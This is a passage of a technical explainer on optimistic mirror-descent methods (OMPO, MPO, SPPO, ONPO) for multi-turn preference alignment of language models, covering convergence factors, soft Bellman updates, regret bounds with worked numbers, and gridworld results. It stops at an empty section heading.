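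$$z_{t+1} = (1+2i\eta)\,z_t - i\eta\, z_{t-1}.$$

A sequence that multiplies $z$ by the same number $\lambda$ at every step satisfies this equation if $\lambda^2 - (1+2i\eta)\lambda + i\eta = 0$. For $\eta < \tfrac12$, the two solutions and their sizes are

$$\lambda = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2} + i\eta, \qquad |\lambda| = \sqrt{\frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}}.$$

Every run is a combination of these two sequences. With $\eta = 0.1$, the smaller $|\lambda|$ is about 0.1, so that sequence disappears almost immediately. The larger is about 0.995, so after 1,000 steps the distance is about 0.6% of its starting value.

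In *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, De Montbrun and Renault (2022) prove that this factor is exact and extend it to every unconstrained bilinear game. On $xy$, the method converges for any step size below $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. The best step size is $\tfrac12$, which shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by nearly 30% per iteration. If the game has many equilibria, the players converge to the one nearest their starting point.

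A larger game $x^\top A y$ splits into separate games of the form $\sigma xy$, one for each nonzero singular value $\sigma$ of $A$, and each behaves as if its step size were $\eta\sigma$. The largest $\sigma$ limits the choice of $\eta$, and the smallest determines how fast the whole game converges. For instance, if $\eta = 0.1$ and two of these games have $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the distance to equilibrium in the second is multiplied by 0.99995 per step, and the second game takes about a hundred times as long to converge as the first.

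Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues give another reading of the same formula. Let $M_{t+1}$ be a prediction of the next gradient, made before the player sees it. For the maximising player, the step is

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,(g_t + M_{t+1} - M_t).$$

The player acts on the new prediction $M_{t+1}$ before it sees the next gradient, and the difference $g_t - M_t$ corrects the error in the last prediction. Using the latest gradient as the prediction, so that $M_{t+1} = g_t$ and $M_t = g_{t-1}$, gives the optimistic step. The player could also use an average of several past gradients as the prediction.

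The prediction is accurate when the opponent moves slowly. In a bilinear game, a player's gradient depends only on the opponent's position, so it changes as much as the opponent moves. On $xy$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the gradient changes by about 10% of the distance from the solution at each step, and extrapolating the last change reduces the error to about 1% of that distance. The prediction is poor if the steps are too large or the opponent changes abruptly. Each player's small steps make the other's predictions more accurate.

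### Gradients and projections

Each player's probabilities must also stay within an allowed set. Many methods take a gradient step and then *project*, or move to the nearest allowed point. In preference training, computing a new gradient requires generating conversations and having the judge compare them. The projection, or whatever replaces it, corresponds to fitting the model to the results. The number of gradients and projections per step therefore matters more than small differences in the convergence factor.

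| Method | Gradients per step | Projections per step | Factor on $xy$, $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent-ascent | 1 | 1 | 1.0050 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 2 | 0.9950 |
| Tseng's method | 2 | 1 | 0.9950 |
| Popov; Rakhlin and Sridharan with the last gradient | 1 | 2 | 0.9949 |
| Forward-reflected-backward; Joulani and co-authors | 1 | 1 | 0.9949 |

The *extragradient* method, due to Korpelevich, takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to take the real step from the starting point. It needs two gradients per step, while the optimistic method needs only one because it estimates the future gradient instead of computing it. After 1,000 gradients on $xy$ at $\eta = 0.1$, extragradient reduces the distance to about 8% of its initial value, and the optimistic method reduces it to 0.6%. Extragradient can take longer steps, but even at its best it multiplies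 the distance by 0.87 for every two gradients, while the optimistic method can multiply it by 0.71 for each gradient.

In 1980, Popov avoided the second gradient by reusing the one from the previous trial step. His method keeps two sequences, a base point and a trial point, so it projects twice per step when there are constraints. Rakhlin and Sridharan gave a more general form in 2013, which accepts any prediction of the next gradient and allows measures other than straight-line distance. Joulani and co-authors used a form with a single projection in 2017.

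*A Forward-Backward Splitting Method for Monotone Inclusions Without Cocoercivity* (Malitsky and Tam, 2018) arrived at the same kind of update from a different field. Its *forward-reflected-backward* method projects $x_t - 2\eta g_t + \eta g_{t-1}$ onto the allowed set. "Forward" refers to the gradient step, "backward" to the projection, and "reflected" to doubling the current gradient and subtracting the previous one. If $\eta < 1/(2L)$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes, the method needs the same assumptions as Tseng's earlier method but only half as many gradients. The paper shows that, without constraints, its method, Popov's and the optimistic gradient are equivalent after a change of variables.

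With constraints, the choice of form affects how one trains a model. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-sequence form for single answers. In each round, the method collects one set of comparisons and fits two policies to it, an auxiliary policy that reflects the evidence so far and the policy that will generate the next answers. Wu, Viano and colleagues use the one-projection form.

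### MPO: one small problem at each state

Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO) is Wu, Viano and colleagues' method without the optimistic correction. It uses the value difference lemma to handle the non-convex objective.

Let $\pi^t$ be the policy after $t-1$ updates, and let $\pi^\star$ be any fixed comparison policy. Let $\bar{Q}_h^t(s,a)$ be the averaged Q function at turn $h$ when both players use $\pi^t$. By the lemma, the amount by which $\pi^\star$ outperforms $\pi^t$ against the opponent $\pi^t$ is a sum of local gains, one for each state, each weighted by the probability $d_h^{\pi^\star}(s)$ that $\pi^\star$ reaches that state.

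Adding this up over all updates gives the *regret*, which is how much more $\pi^\star$ would have earned against the same opponents. The weights depend only on $\pi^\star$, so they are the same at every update, and we can add up the local gains separately for each state. The total regret is therefore a fixed weighted average of the regrets at each state, and it is small if they are all small.

This splits the game into one small problem per state: choose probabilities for the answers, observe how well each answer would have done, and adjust. MPO solves each with *mirror descent*, which maximises the estimated payoff minus a cost for moving away from the current policy:

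$$\pi_h^{t+1}(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\max_{p}\; \sum_a p(a)\,\bar{Q}_h^t(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_h^t(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size. If the cost were half the squared straight-line distance divided by $\beta$, this would be an ordinary gradient step followed by a projection. With KL divergence, setting the derivative to zero gives an explicit answer, the *exponential-weights* update:

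$$\pi_h^{t+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_h^t(a \mid s)\; e^{\beta \bar{Q}_h^t(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} \pi_h^t(b \mid s)\; e^{\beta \bar{Q}_h^t(s,b)}}.$$

The new probabilities are always positive and add up to 1, so no projection is necessary. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero, so the starting policy must give every answer a positive probability.

The KL term compares each policy with the previous one, not with the reference policy, so it controls the speed of training without changing the game's equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes a permanent KL penalty unnecessary. This is plausible over a few rounds. In the single-turn case, each MPO update multiplies the odds between any two answers by at most $e^\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ three updates change them by at most 35%. But the limit weakens with every further update, and no term pulls the policy back toward the reference.

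With the exact Q function, MPO also escapes the trap in the running example. Against an opponent who always plays B, plain gradient steps from $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$ ended with the policy never opening with A. With $\beta = 1$, each exponential-weights update multiplies the odds of C over D by $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$. After two updates, $q$ is 0.55 and $p$ has dropped only to 0.07. Opening with A is now better than opening with B, so $p$ starts to rise.

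### OMPO, line by line

OMPO applies the optimistic step to the game over occupancy measures. Wu, Viano and colleagues call this optimistic online *gradient* descent in their preprint and optimistic online *mirror* descent in the version published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. The later name fits the method better because the update can use an entropy as its distance. For each opening request, the algorithm is as follows.

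1. Start with the occupancy measure of the reference policy, $d^1$, and set $d^0 = d^1$.

2. At update $t$, calculate the average payoff $\bar{r}_h^t(s,a)$ of each answer in each state, which is its chance of beating the current policy at the same turn.

3. Predict the next payoffs by extrapolating from the last two sets:
$$\tilde{r}_h^t(s,a) = 2\,\bar{r}_h^t(s,a) - \bar{r}_h^{t-1}(s,a).$$

4. Find the best occupancy measure for the predicted payoffs, at a cost for moving away from the current one:
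$$d^{t+1} = \arg\max_{d \in \mathcal{F}}\; \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d_h(s,a)\,\tilde{r}_h^t(s,a) - \mathbb{D}(d, d^t).$$

5. After $T$ updates, average $d^1, \ldots, d^T$ and read back the policy.

The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains every $d$ that satisfies the flow constraints. $\mathbb{D}$ is a *Bregman divergence*, one of a family of distance-like measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence. Because $d^0 = d^1$, the first prediction is $\bar{r}^1$, so the first step is an ordinary, non-optimistic step.

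These lines use no Q function. Each payoff is for a single turn, and the flow constraints account for an answer's effect on later turns, because raising the probability of an answer also raises the probability of everything that can follow it. Line 4 must therefore choose all the turns together.

With squared distance, line 4 is a projection onto the polytope of occupancy measures. This projection is impractical for real conversations because the polytope has a variable for every possible conversation.

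### Turning the projection into a policy update

Wu, Viano and colleagues avoid the projection by choosing a divergence that suits the flow constraints. The *conditional relative entropy* between two occupancy measures at turn $h$ is the KL divergence between their policies at each state, weighted by how often the new one reaches the state:

$$\mathcal{H}(d_h, d_h^t) = \sum_s d_h(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_h^t(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

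For a single turn, this is too weak for the convergence proof. Two policies can answer identically at turn $h$ but reach it by different routes, so their occupancy measures differ while $\mathcal{H}$ is zero. Wu, Viano and colleagues therefore charge each turn for the changes at all turns up to and including it. Turn $h$ is then counted $H-h+1$ times, which is the same as giving it the smaller step size $\beta_h = \beta/(H-h+1)$. Line 4 becomes

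$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_s d_h^{\pi}(s) \left[\sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\,\tilde{r}_h^t(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta_h}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_h^t(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right].$$

One can solve this backwards from the last turn. Nothing follows turn $H$, so at each state there we face the same small problem as in MPO, with $\tilde{r}_H^t$ in place of the Q function. Its solution is an exponential-weights update, and the best value it can reach is the logarithm of the update's denominator, divided by the step size. That number is what it is worth to arrive at the state, so we add it to the payoffs of the answers at turn $H-1$ that lead there and repeat the calculation. For every turn, with $V_{H+1} = 0$, this gives

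$$Q_h(s,a) = \tilde{r}_h^t(s,a) + \sum_{\hat{s}} f(\hat{s} \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(\hat{s}),$$

$$V_h(s) = \frac{1}{\beta_h} \log \sum_a \pi_h^t(a \mid s)\; e^{\beta_h Q_h(s,a)},$$

$$\pi_h^{t+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_h^t(a \mid s)\; e^{\beta_h Q_h(s,a)}.$$

The first two lines are the *soft Bellman equations*, and the values $V_h(s)$ are the Lagrange multipliers of the flow constraints. The third line gives a policy, and every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints, so no projection is needed.

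The ordinary value of a later state is the average of $Q$ under the current policy. The soft value also accounts for how the same update will improve the policy at that state. For example, if C is worth 0.9, D is worth 0.1, and the policy chooses C 20% of the time, the ordinary value is 0.26. The soft value is 0.319 with a step size of 1, and 0.265 with a step size of 0.1.

As the step gets smaller, the two therefore converge. Wu, Viano and colleagues prove that the soft value is never below the average of the soft $Q$, and exceeds it by at most $\beta_h Q_{\max}^2$ if $Q$ is at most $Q_{\max}$ and $\beta_h \le 1/Q_{\max}$. They use this to justify replacing the soft equations with ordinary ones in practice. But the bound is for a single turn, and the errors from later turns add up. $Q_{\max}$ is also large in a long conversation, so the replacement is safest when there are few turns or the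 step is small.

They also analyze a divergence that adds ordinary relative entropy to the conditional one. It leads to the same kind of policy update, but finding its $Q$ function requires minimising a sum of logarithms of exponentials, and they report that the value update is often numerically unstable.

The ordinary Q function is linear in the payoffs, so with ordinary equations the extrapolation passes straight through it:

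$$\pi_h^{t+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_h^t(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\beta_h\big[\,2\,\bar{Q}_h^{\pi^t,\pi^t}(s,a) - \bar{Q}_h^{\pi^t,\pi^{t-1}}(s,a)\,\big]\Big).$$

Both terms in the exponent are computed as if the current policy will continue the conversation. The first uses the current policy as the opponent, and the second uses the previous policy. Apart from the turn-dependent step size, OMPO differs from MPO only in this exponent. The sampled version used on language models starts from the same formula.

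### Why one copy of the model is enough

A zero-sum game normally needs two learners, but one is enough here if the judge is symmetric, because both learners would always make the same update. Symmetric means that $r(s,a,s',a') = 1 - r(s',a',s,a)$.

Suppose both players have had the same occupancy measures up to update $t$. The maximising player then uses the predicted payoffs $2\bar{r}^t - \bar{r}^{t-1}$. The other player wants to minimise the maximiser's payoff, which for each of its own answers is one minus that answer's chance of winning. Its prediction is

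$$2\,(1 - \bar{r}^t) - (1 - \bar{r}^{t-1}) = 1 - (2\bar{r}^t - \bar{r}^{t-1}).$$

Every occupancy measure sums to 1 at each turn, so the constant 1 contributes the same amount whatever the player does. Minimising the remaining terms is the same as maximising $2\bar{r}^t - \bar{r}^{t-1}$. Both players start from the same reference policy, so they solve the same problem at every step and get the same $d^{t+1}$.

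A single copy can still represent both players when the judge favors whichever conversation comes first, as long as the bias is equally large for every pair, because it then only changes the constant. If the bias varies from pair to pair, the two players' problems differ, and a single copy no longer represents both.

Training one copy saves memory and computation but doesn't prevent circling. Two identical players can keep responding to each other's latest policy and repeat the same loop, as they do in the running example.

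### Two steps beside SPPO

With one turn, the Q function is just the chance of winning, and the OMPO update reduces to

$$\pi^{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi^t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,[\,2P(y \succ \pi^t) - P(y \succ \pi^{t-1})\,]\big).$$

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), an earlier method for single answers, uses the plain version:

$$\pi^{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi^t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,P(y \succ \pi^t)\big).$$

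We can compare the two methods by treating the three finished conversations AC, AD and B as single answers. We start with equal weights and $\beta = 1$. Against this mixture, AC wins 56.7% of the time, AD 43.3% and B 50%. Both methods make the same first update, which raises the weight of AC and lowers that of AD. Against the new mixture, AC wins 57.1% of the time, AD 43.8% and B 48.2%.

SPPO uses these win rates unchanged, while OMPO extrapolates them to 57.5%, 44.3% and 46.4%. The main difference is in the figure for B, which does worse as AC becomes more common, because OMPO extrapolates that decline. After the second OMPO update, B does win 46.4% of the time. OMPO's prediction is also closer than SPPO's figure for AD, but slightly less accurate for AC.

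| | AC | AD | B | KL divergence of the policy from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0437 |
| After one update, both methods | 35.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% | 0.0452 |
| After two updates, SPPO | 38.1% | 29.2% | 32.6% | 0.0467 |
| After two updates, OMPO | 38.4% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 0.0439 |
| Equilibrium | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |

The policies look almost the same, but SPPO has moved further from equilibrium and OMPO has started to come back. SPPO's drift is not an accident of the starting point. If $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium, the update changes the divergence by

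$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi^{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi^t) = \log \sum_y \pi^t(y)\, e^{\beta P(y \succ \pi^t)} - \beta \sum_y \pi^*(y)\, P(y \succ \pi^t).$$

All three conversations tie against $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ ties against any policy, and the last term is $\beta/2$. The logarithm is at least $\beta$ times the average of $P(y \succ \pi^t)$ under $\pi^t$, which is also $\beta/2$ because a policy ties against itself. The divergence therefore rises at every update unless the policy is already at equilibrium.

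Near equilibrium, the example behaves like the game $xy$ with a step size of about 0.18. Each update moves SPPO about 1.6% farther from the equilibrium and OMPO about 1.7% closer, and both circle it about once every 35 updates.

The two-policy method of Zhang and colleagues uses the same update as OMPO here, except that its first step is twice as long. Their auxiliary policy is $\pi'_{t+1} \propto \pi'_t\, e^{\beta r_t}$, where $r_t$ is the list of win rates against $\pi^t$, and the policy used for play is $\pi^{t+1} \propto \pi'_{t+1}\, e^{\beta r_t}$. Eliminating the auxiliary policy gives $\pi^{t+1} \propto \pi^t\, e^{\beta(2r_t - r_{t-1})}$. The second fit in each round is therefore redundant when the updates are exact, but with a neural network, two approximate fits may give a different result from one.

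Zhang and colleagues give three rounds as a typical length for training a language model this way. With $\beta = 1$ in this example, three rounds cover less than a tenth of a lap, so a plain method would hardly have begun to circle by the end of training.

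## What the convergence theorem promises for the averaged policy

In the three-answer example, OMPO and a plain method barely differed after two updates. The difference shows over many updates, and Wu, Viano and colleagues prove how many are enough in two theorems, one for MPO and one for OMPO. Both theorems are about the averaged policy, which is recovered from the average of all the occupancy measures produced during training.

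### The two bounds

MPO reaches an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium after at most

$$T_{\text{MPO}} = \frac{16\,H^4 \log(1/\pi_{\min})}{\epsilon^2}$$

updates. As before, $\epsilon$ is the edge over $H/2$ that an opponent may still have, totalled over all $H$ turns. $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the starting policy gives to any answer in any state. The theorem also fixes the step size at $\beta = \sqrt{\log(1/\pi_{\min})/(TH^2)}$, which works out to $\epsilon/(4H^3)$.

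For OMPO the bound is

$$T_{\text{OMPO}} = \frac{10\,H \log(1/d_{\min})}{\beta\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest occupancy under the starting policy, meaning the probability of the rarest conversation up to and including some answer. The step size $\beta$ can be any positive number up to $1/\sqrt{2\lambda}$, where the divergence $\mathbb{D}$ in the update must satisfy $\mathbb{D}(p,q) \ge \|p-q\|_1^2/(2\lambda)$ and $\|p-q\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between $p$ and $q$. Both divergences that Wu, Viano and colleagues propose have $\lambda = 1$.

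Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples MPO's bound but only doubles OMPO's. Swamy and colleagues had earlier proved a bound for games with a single final verdict that also grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, but with $H^2$ in place of MPO's $H^4$. The extra $H^2$ comes from adding up $H$ verdicts, which makes the payoffs up to $H$ times as large. If we measure the error per verdict, so that $\epsilon = H\delta$, MPO's bound grows as $H^2/\delta^2$, like theirs.

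### Why the plain method needs small steps

Because MPO splits the game into one small problem per state, its proof only has to bound the regret at each state. Over $T$ updates, a standard result for exponential weights limits that regret to

$$\frac{\log(1/\pi_{\min})}{\beta} + \beta\, T H^2.$$

The first term comes from starting far from the best policy, and larger steps reduce it. The second term comes from updating the policy using payoffs that may be out of date. It contains the squared size of the payoffs, which is at most $H^2$, and it grows with every update even if the payoffs have stopped changing.

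The total is smallest when the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes it $2H\sqrt{T\log(1/\pi_{\min})}$. Summing this over $H$ turns and two players and dividing by $T$ bounds the average regret by $4H^2\sqrt{\log(1/\pi_{\min})/T}$. Setting this bound equal to $\epsilon$ gives the theorem.

### How the optimistic proof works

The proof for OMPO replaces the size of the payoffs with how much they change. Let $d^t$ and $e^t$ be the occupancy measures of the maximising and minimising players, and let $\bar r^t$ be the first player's payoffs against $e^t$. Their latest change is $\Delta^t = \bar r^t - \bar r^{t-1}$, so the prediction is $\bar r^t + \Delta^t$. The notation $\langle \bar r, d\rangle$ means the sum of payoff times occupancy. With several turns, every term below is a sum over turns.

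The first step uses the fact that $d^{t+1}$ is the best choice for the predicted payoffs. For any other occupancy measure $d^*$, it follows that

$$\beta\,\langle \bar r^t + \Delta^t,\; d^* - d^{t+1}\rangle \;\le\; \mathbb{D}(d^*,d^t) - \mathbb{D}(d^*,d^{t+1}) - \mathbb{D}(d^{t+1},d^t).$$

If the predicted payoffs favor $d^*$ over the new policy, then the update must have moved closer to $d^*$.

The next step replaces the prediction with the payoffs that actually follow, $\bar r^{t+1}$. The prediction error is $\Delta^{t+1} - \Delta^t$, a change in a change. Most of it goes into a *potential*, a quantity that measures the remaining distance to $d^*$:

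$$\Phi^t = \mathbb{D}(d^*,d^t) - \beta\,\langle \Delta^t,\, d^*-d^t\rangle.$$

After rearranging, the regret at the next update satisfies

$$\beta\,\langle \bar r^{t+1},\, d^*-d^{t+1}\rangle \;\le\; \Phi^t - \Phi^{t+1} - \mathbb{D}(d^{t+1},d^t) + \beta\,\langle \Delta^t,\, d^{t+1}-d^t\rangle.$$

For a plain update, the corresponding last term contains the whole payoff $\bar r^t$ instead of the change $\Delta^t$, which can be much smaller. In the first update of the three-answer example, the largest payoff was 0.567, but no payoff changed by more than 0.018.

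The last term is a product of two movements, and a product is never larger than a suitably weighted sum of squares. It is therefore at most

$$\beta^2\lambda\,\|\Delta^t\|_\infty^2 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{D}(d^{t+1},d^t),$$

where $\|\Delta^t\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any payoff. The second part uses up half of the negative term $-\mathbb{D}(d^{t+1},d^t)$. The first part depends only on how far the opponent moved, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and so $\|\Delta^t\|_\infty \le \|e^t - e^{t-1}\|_1$.

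The same inequality holds for the other player, and adding the two bounds the sum of the players' regrets. Each inequality has a positive term for the opponent's last movement, which makes the player's predictions worse, and a negative term for the player's own movement. If $\beta$ is small enough, the negative terms of one player cancel the positive terms of the other.

The only remaining term, $\Phi^t - \Phi^{t+1}$, *telescopes* when summed over all updates, meaning that the intermediate $\Phi$ terms cancel and only the first and last remain. Wu, Viano and colleagues bound this difference by $2\log(1/d_{\min}) + 8\beta$ per turn, regardless of the number of updates. Dividing by $\beta T$ gives an average regret that shrinks as $1/T$ with a fixed step size.

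It remains to show that low regret makes the averaged policy hard to beat. Let $V(d,e)$ be the first player's payoff. The two players' average regrets add up to

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(d^*,e^t) - V(d^t,e^*)\big] = V(d^*,\bar e) - V(\bar d, e^*),$$

where $\bar d$ and $\bar e$ are the averages. If $d^*$ and $e^*$ are the best responses to these averages, the right side is the duality gap. This equality is where the proof relies most directly on bilinearity, because the average payoff equals the payoff of the average only if the payoff is linear in each player's variables. The earlier steps use it too. Linearity in a player's own variables makes $\langle \bar r^t, d^*-d^t\rangle$ the exact gain from switching to $d^*$, and linearity in the opponent's lets us bound the change in payoffs by the opponent's movement.

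### How large the step can be

The cancellation depends on the step size. By the condition on $\mathbb{D}$, the positive term $\beta^2\lambda\|e^t-e^{t-1}\|_1^2$ is at most $2\beta^2\lambda^2\,\mathbb{D}(e^t,e^{t-1})$. The negative term $\tfrac12\mathbb{D}(e^t,e^{t-1})$ must cancel this bound, which for $\lambda = 1$ requires $2\beta^2 \le \tfrac12$, or $\beta \le \tfrac12$. The first version of the theorem allows $\beta$ up to $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, where the bound is twice as large as the negative term.

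The theorem's limit on $\beta$ is still valid, because the estimate of the payoff change is twice as large as necessary. An occupancy measure sums to 1 at each turn, so its changes sum to zero. Subtracting $\tfrac12$ from every payoff therefore leaves $\Delta^t$ unchanged and puts the payoffs between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. This gives $\|\Delta^t\|_\infty \le \tfrac12\|e^t-e^{t-1}\|_1$. The bound on the positive term falls to a quarter of its earlier value, and the cancellation works for any $\beta \le 1$.

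Using $\beta = \tfrac12$ instead of 0.71 raises the bound by 41% but doesn't change the rate. In the abstract of the published version by Wu, Viano and colleagues, the number of updates is still proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

### Reading the bounds with numbers

In a three-turn conversation with $\epsilon = 0.1$, an opponent could win at most 53.3% of comparisons on average. If the starting policy chooses among ten equally likely answers at each turn and the user's replies are fixed, then $\pi_{\min} = 1/10$ and $d_{\min} = 1/1000$. The bounds are then about 4,100 updates for OMPO with $\beta = 0.5$ and about 298,000 for MPO.

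A language model's answers are much less likely than that. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability $e^{-2}$ (about 14%), has probability $e^{-200}$. If every answer had this probability, the bounds would be 360,000 updates for OMPO and about 26 million for MPO. The bounds grow more slowly than the number of possible answers because they depend only on its logarithm.

Both of these upper bounds are loose. The theorems bound the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability in a symmetric game. OMPO's proof also rounds $2\log(1/d_{\min}) + 8\beta$ up to $10\log(1/d_{\min})$. MPO's proof assumes every payoff could be as large as $H$, although only one verdict remains at the last turn. It also uses a version of the exponential-weights result whose second term is eight times larger than necessary.

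Without this slack, the number of updates needed for three turns falls to about $21L/\epsilon^2$ for MPO with the best fixed step size, and to $(6L/\beta + 1.5)/\epsilon$ for OMPO, where $L = \log(1/\pi_{\min})$.

| Probability of each answer | MPO, as stated | OMPO, as stated | MPO, tightened | OMPO, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/10$ | 298,000 | 4,100 | 4,800 | 290 |
| $e^{-200}$ | 26 million | 360,000 | 420,000 | 24,000 |

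As stated, the bounds suggest that OMPO is 72 times faster in both cases. After tightening, the ratio falls to about 17. OMPO does have a better rate, but much of its apparent advantage at this accuracy comes from the looser constants in MPO's proof. The rate matters more as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so both ratios would be about ten times larger at $\epsilon = 0.01$.

Longer conversations also widen the difference. With ten equally likely answers and the same allowed edge per turn, going from three turns to ten raises the stated bounds to about 13,800 updates for OMPO and 3.3 million for MPO.

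### The cost of rare answers

The number $d_{\min}$ makes OMPO's bound too pessimistic when the user's replies are random. Suppose the user has 1,000 equally likely replies after each answer. The rarest conversation up to the third answer then has probability $10^{-9}$ instead of $10^{-3}$, and the stated bound triples to about 12,400 updates. If the user never gives some reply, $d_{\min}$ is zero unless we exclude the states that follow it.

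But the quantity that matters in the proof is the divergence between a policy's occupancy measure and the starting one. The user's reply probabilities cancel here, as they do in the KL penalty on whole conversations:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d_h^{\pi}\,\|\,d_h^{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{h}\log\frac{\pi_k(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}\right] \le\; h\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}.$$

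We can therefore replace $\log(1/d_{\min})$ with $H\log(1/\pi_{\min})$, and the bound goes back to 4,100 updates, however unpredictable the user is.

The algorithm really can take longer when $\pi_{\min}$ is smaller. Suppose there is one turn with two answers, A and B. A always beats B, but the starting policy gives A with probability $e^{-200}$. A's chance of winning is always 50 percentage points higher than B's, whatever the opponent does. With $\beta = 0.5$, each update multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.25}$, so A needs 800 updates to become as likely as B. Extrapolating the payoffs doesn't help, because the gap between them never changes.

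The averaged policy takes longer still, because it includes the roughly 800 early policies that almost always give B. Its exploitability after $T$ updates is about $400/T$, which reaches 0.1 at $T = 4{,}000$. The theorem's bound here is 40,000 updates. The tightened calculation lowers it to 4,005, which leaves little slack.

We often care less about the rarest answers. The regret inequality holds separately for each comparison policy, so it also gives a guarantee against a limited set of opponents. If an opponent never makes an answer more than 100 times as likely as the starting policy does, its divergence from the starting policy grows by at most $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ per turn. With three turns, about 8,300 updates are enough to keep any such opponent from gaining more than 0.1, even if some answers have probability $e^{-200}$ or less. This guarantee is weaker, but probably more relevant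 for a model that stays fairly close to its starting point.

### What the theorem assumes about each update

The theorems measure convergence in updates, and each update uses exact average payoffs. With ten answers per turn and a deterministic user, three turns give 1,110 pairs of state and answer, and the judge's table has 1,010,100 entries. A computer can handle a table that size, but training a real model requires estimating the averages from samples. Zhang and colleagues point out that estimating one answer's win rate to within 0.1 can take more than 100 queries to the judge. The number of updates in the theorems is therefore a poor guide to the number of comparisons that training needs.

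Each update must also be exact at every state, which fitting a neural network to a batch of conversations can't achieve.

The assumption that every answer has positive probability is easier to satisfy, but it can fail because many sampling methods discard the least likely tokens. If training uses such a method throughout, the guarantee covers only opponents restricted in the same way.

Wu, Viano and colleagues list the fixed horizon as a limitation. Conversations usually have no fixed length, but one can set a maximum and treat the missing turns as empty. The bounds then depend on the maximum length, even if most conversations are short. An infinite horizon would need a different proof, with some form of discounting to keep the total payoff finite.

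### The same rate for single answers

Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), the two-policy method of Zhang and colleagues, has a similar guarantee for single answers. Let $D$ be the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting policy. They prove that plain mirror descent has a duality gap of at most $4\sqrt{D}/\sqrt{T}$, and they state a bound of $4\sqrt{D}/T$ for ONPO with step size $\eta = \min\{\tfrac12, \sqrt{D}\}$. The proof for ONPO uses the same cancellation, which requires $\eta \le \tfrac12$.

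The $1/T$ rate holds, but the constant seems to be wrong when $D > \tfrac14$. The proof bounds each player's total regret by $D/\eta + \eta$, which equals $2\sqrt{D}$ if $\eta = \sqrt{D}$. But when $D > \tfrac14$, the step size is $\tfrac12$, so the regret bound is $2D + \tfrac12$ and the duality gap is at most $(4D+1)/T$. $D$ usually exceeds $\tfrac14$, since even two equally likely answers have $D = \log 2 \approx 0.69$.

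The difference matters in the example with A and B, where $D = 200$. The duality gap of the averaged policy is about $800/T$ once $T$ is well above 800, whereas the published formula would give $57/T$. The effect of a rare answer grows in proportion to $D$, as in OMPO's theorem, and a square root would make it look much smaller.

Applying ONPO at every state is not enough to extend the rate to conversations. Zhang and colleagues sketch such an extension, replacing the win rate with the Q function, and leave its implementation to future work. The proof is harder because a Q function changes with both the opponent's policy and the player's own later choices. The negative terms at each state are weighted by how often the comparison policy visits that state, but the changes in the Q function depend on policy changes at other states with other weights, so the negative terms may not cancel them.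 With occupancy measures, each player's payoffs depend only on the opponent, so the single-answer argument carries over.

### Ten random gridworlds

Wu, Viano and colleagues tested both methods on problems small enough for exact calculation. They generated ten random *gridworlds*, simple environments in which an agent moves between positions, each with 1 to 100 states and 2 to 10 actions. After each update, they calculated the average exploitability across the ten environments. OMPO reached a very low exploitability after about 100 updates, while MPO needed about 2,000.

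This agrees with the theory in that OMPO is clearly faster and both methods need far fewer updates than the bounds stated for even a small three-turn conversation. The twentyfold difference is also close to the tightened ratio of 17, but that may be a coincidence because the games are different. Counting updates to a single level of exploitability can't confirm the rates themselves. Confirming them would require reducing the target error repeatedly and checking that MPO's number of updates grows as the square of OMPO's. Both methods also use exact Q functions in this test, so it isolates the effect of the optimistic step from the errors of sampling and fitting a neural network.

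## Where the guarantee stops: final policies, noise and neural networks

OMPO's convergence theorem applies to the average of all the policies that training produces, but people who train a language model deploy the last one. The theorem also assumes that payoffs are known exactly and that each probability can change independently. In practice, people estimate payoffs from samples, and each update to the model's weights changes all the probabilities together.

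### Does the last policy converge?

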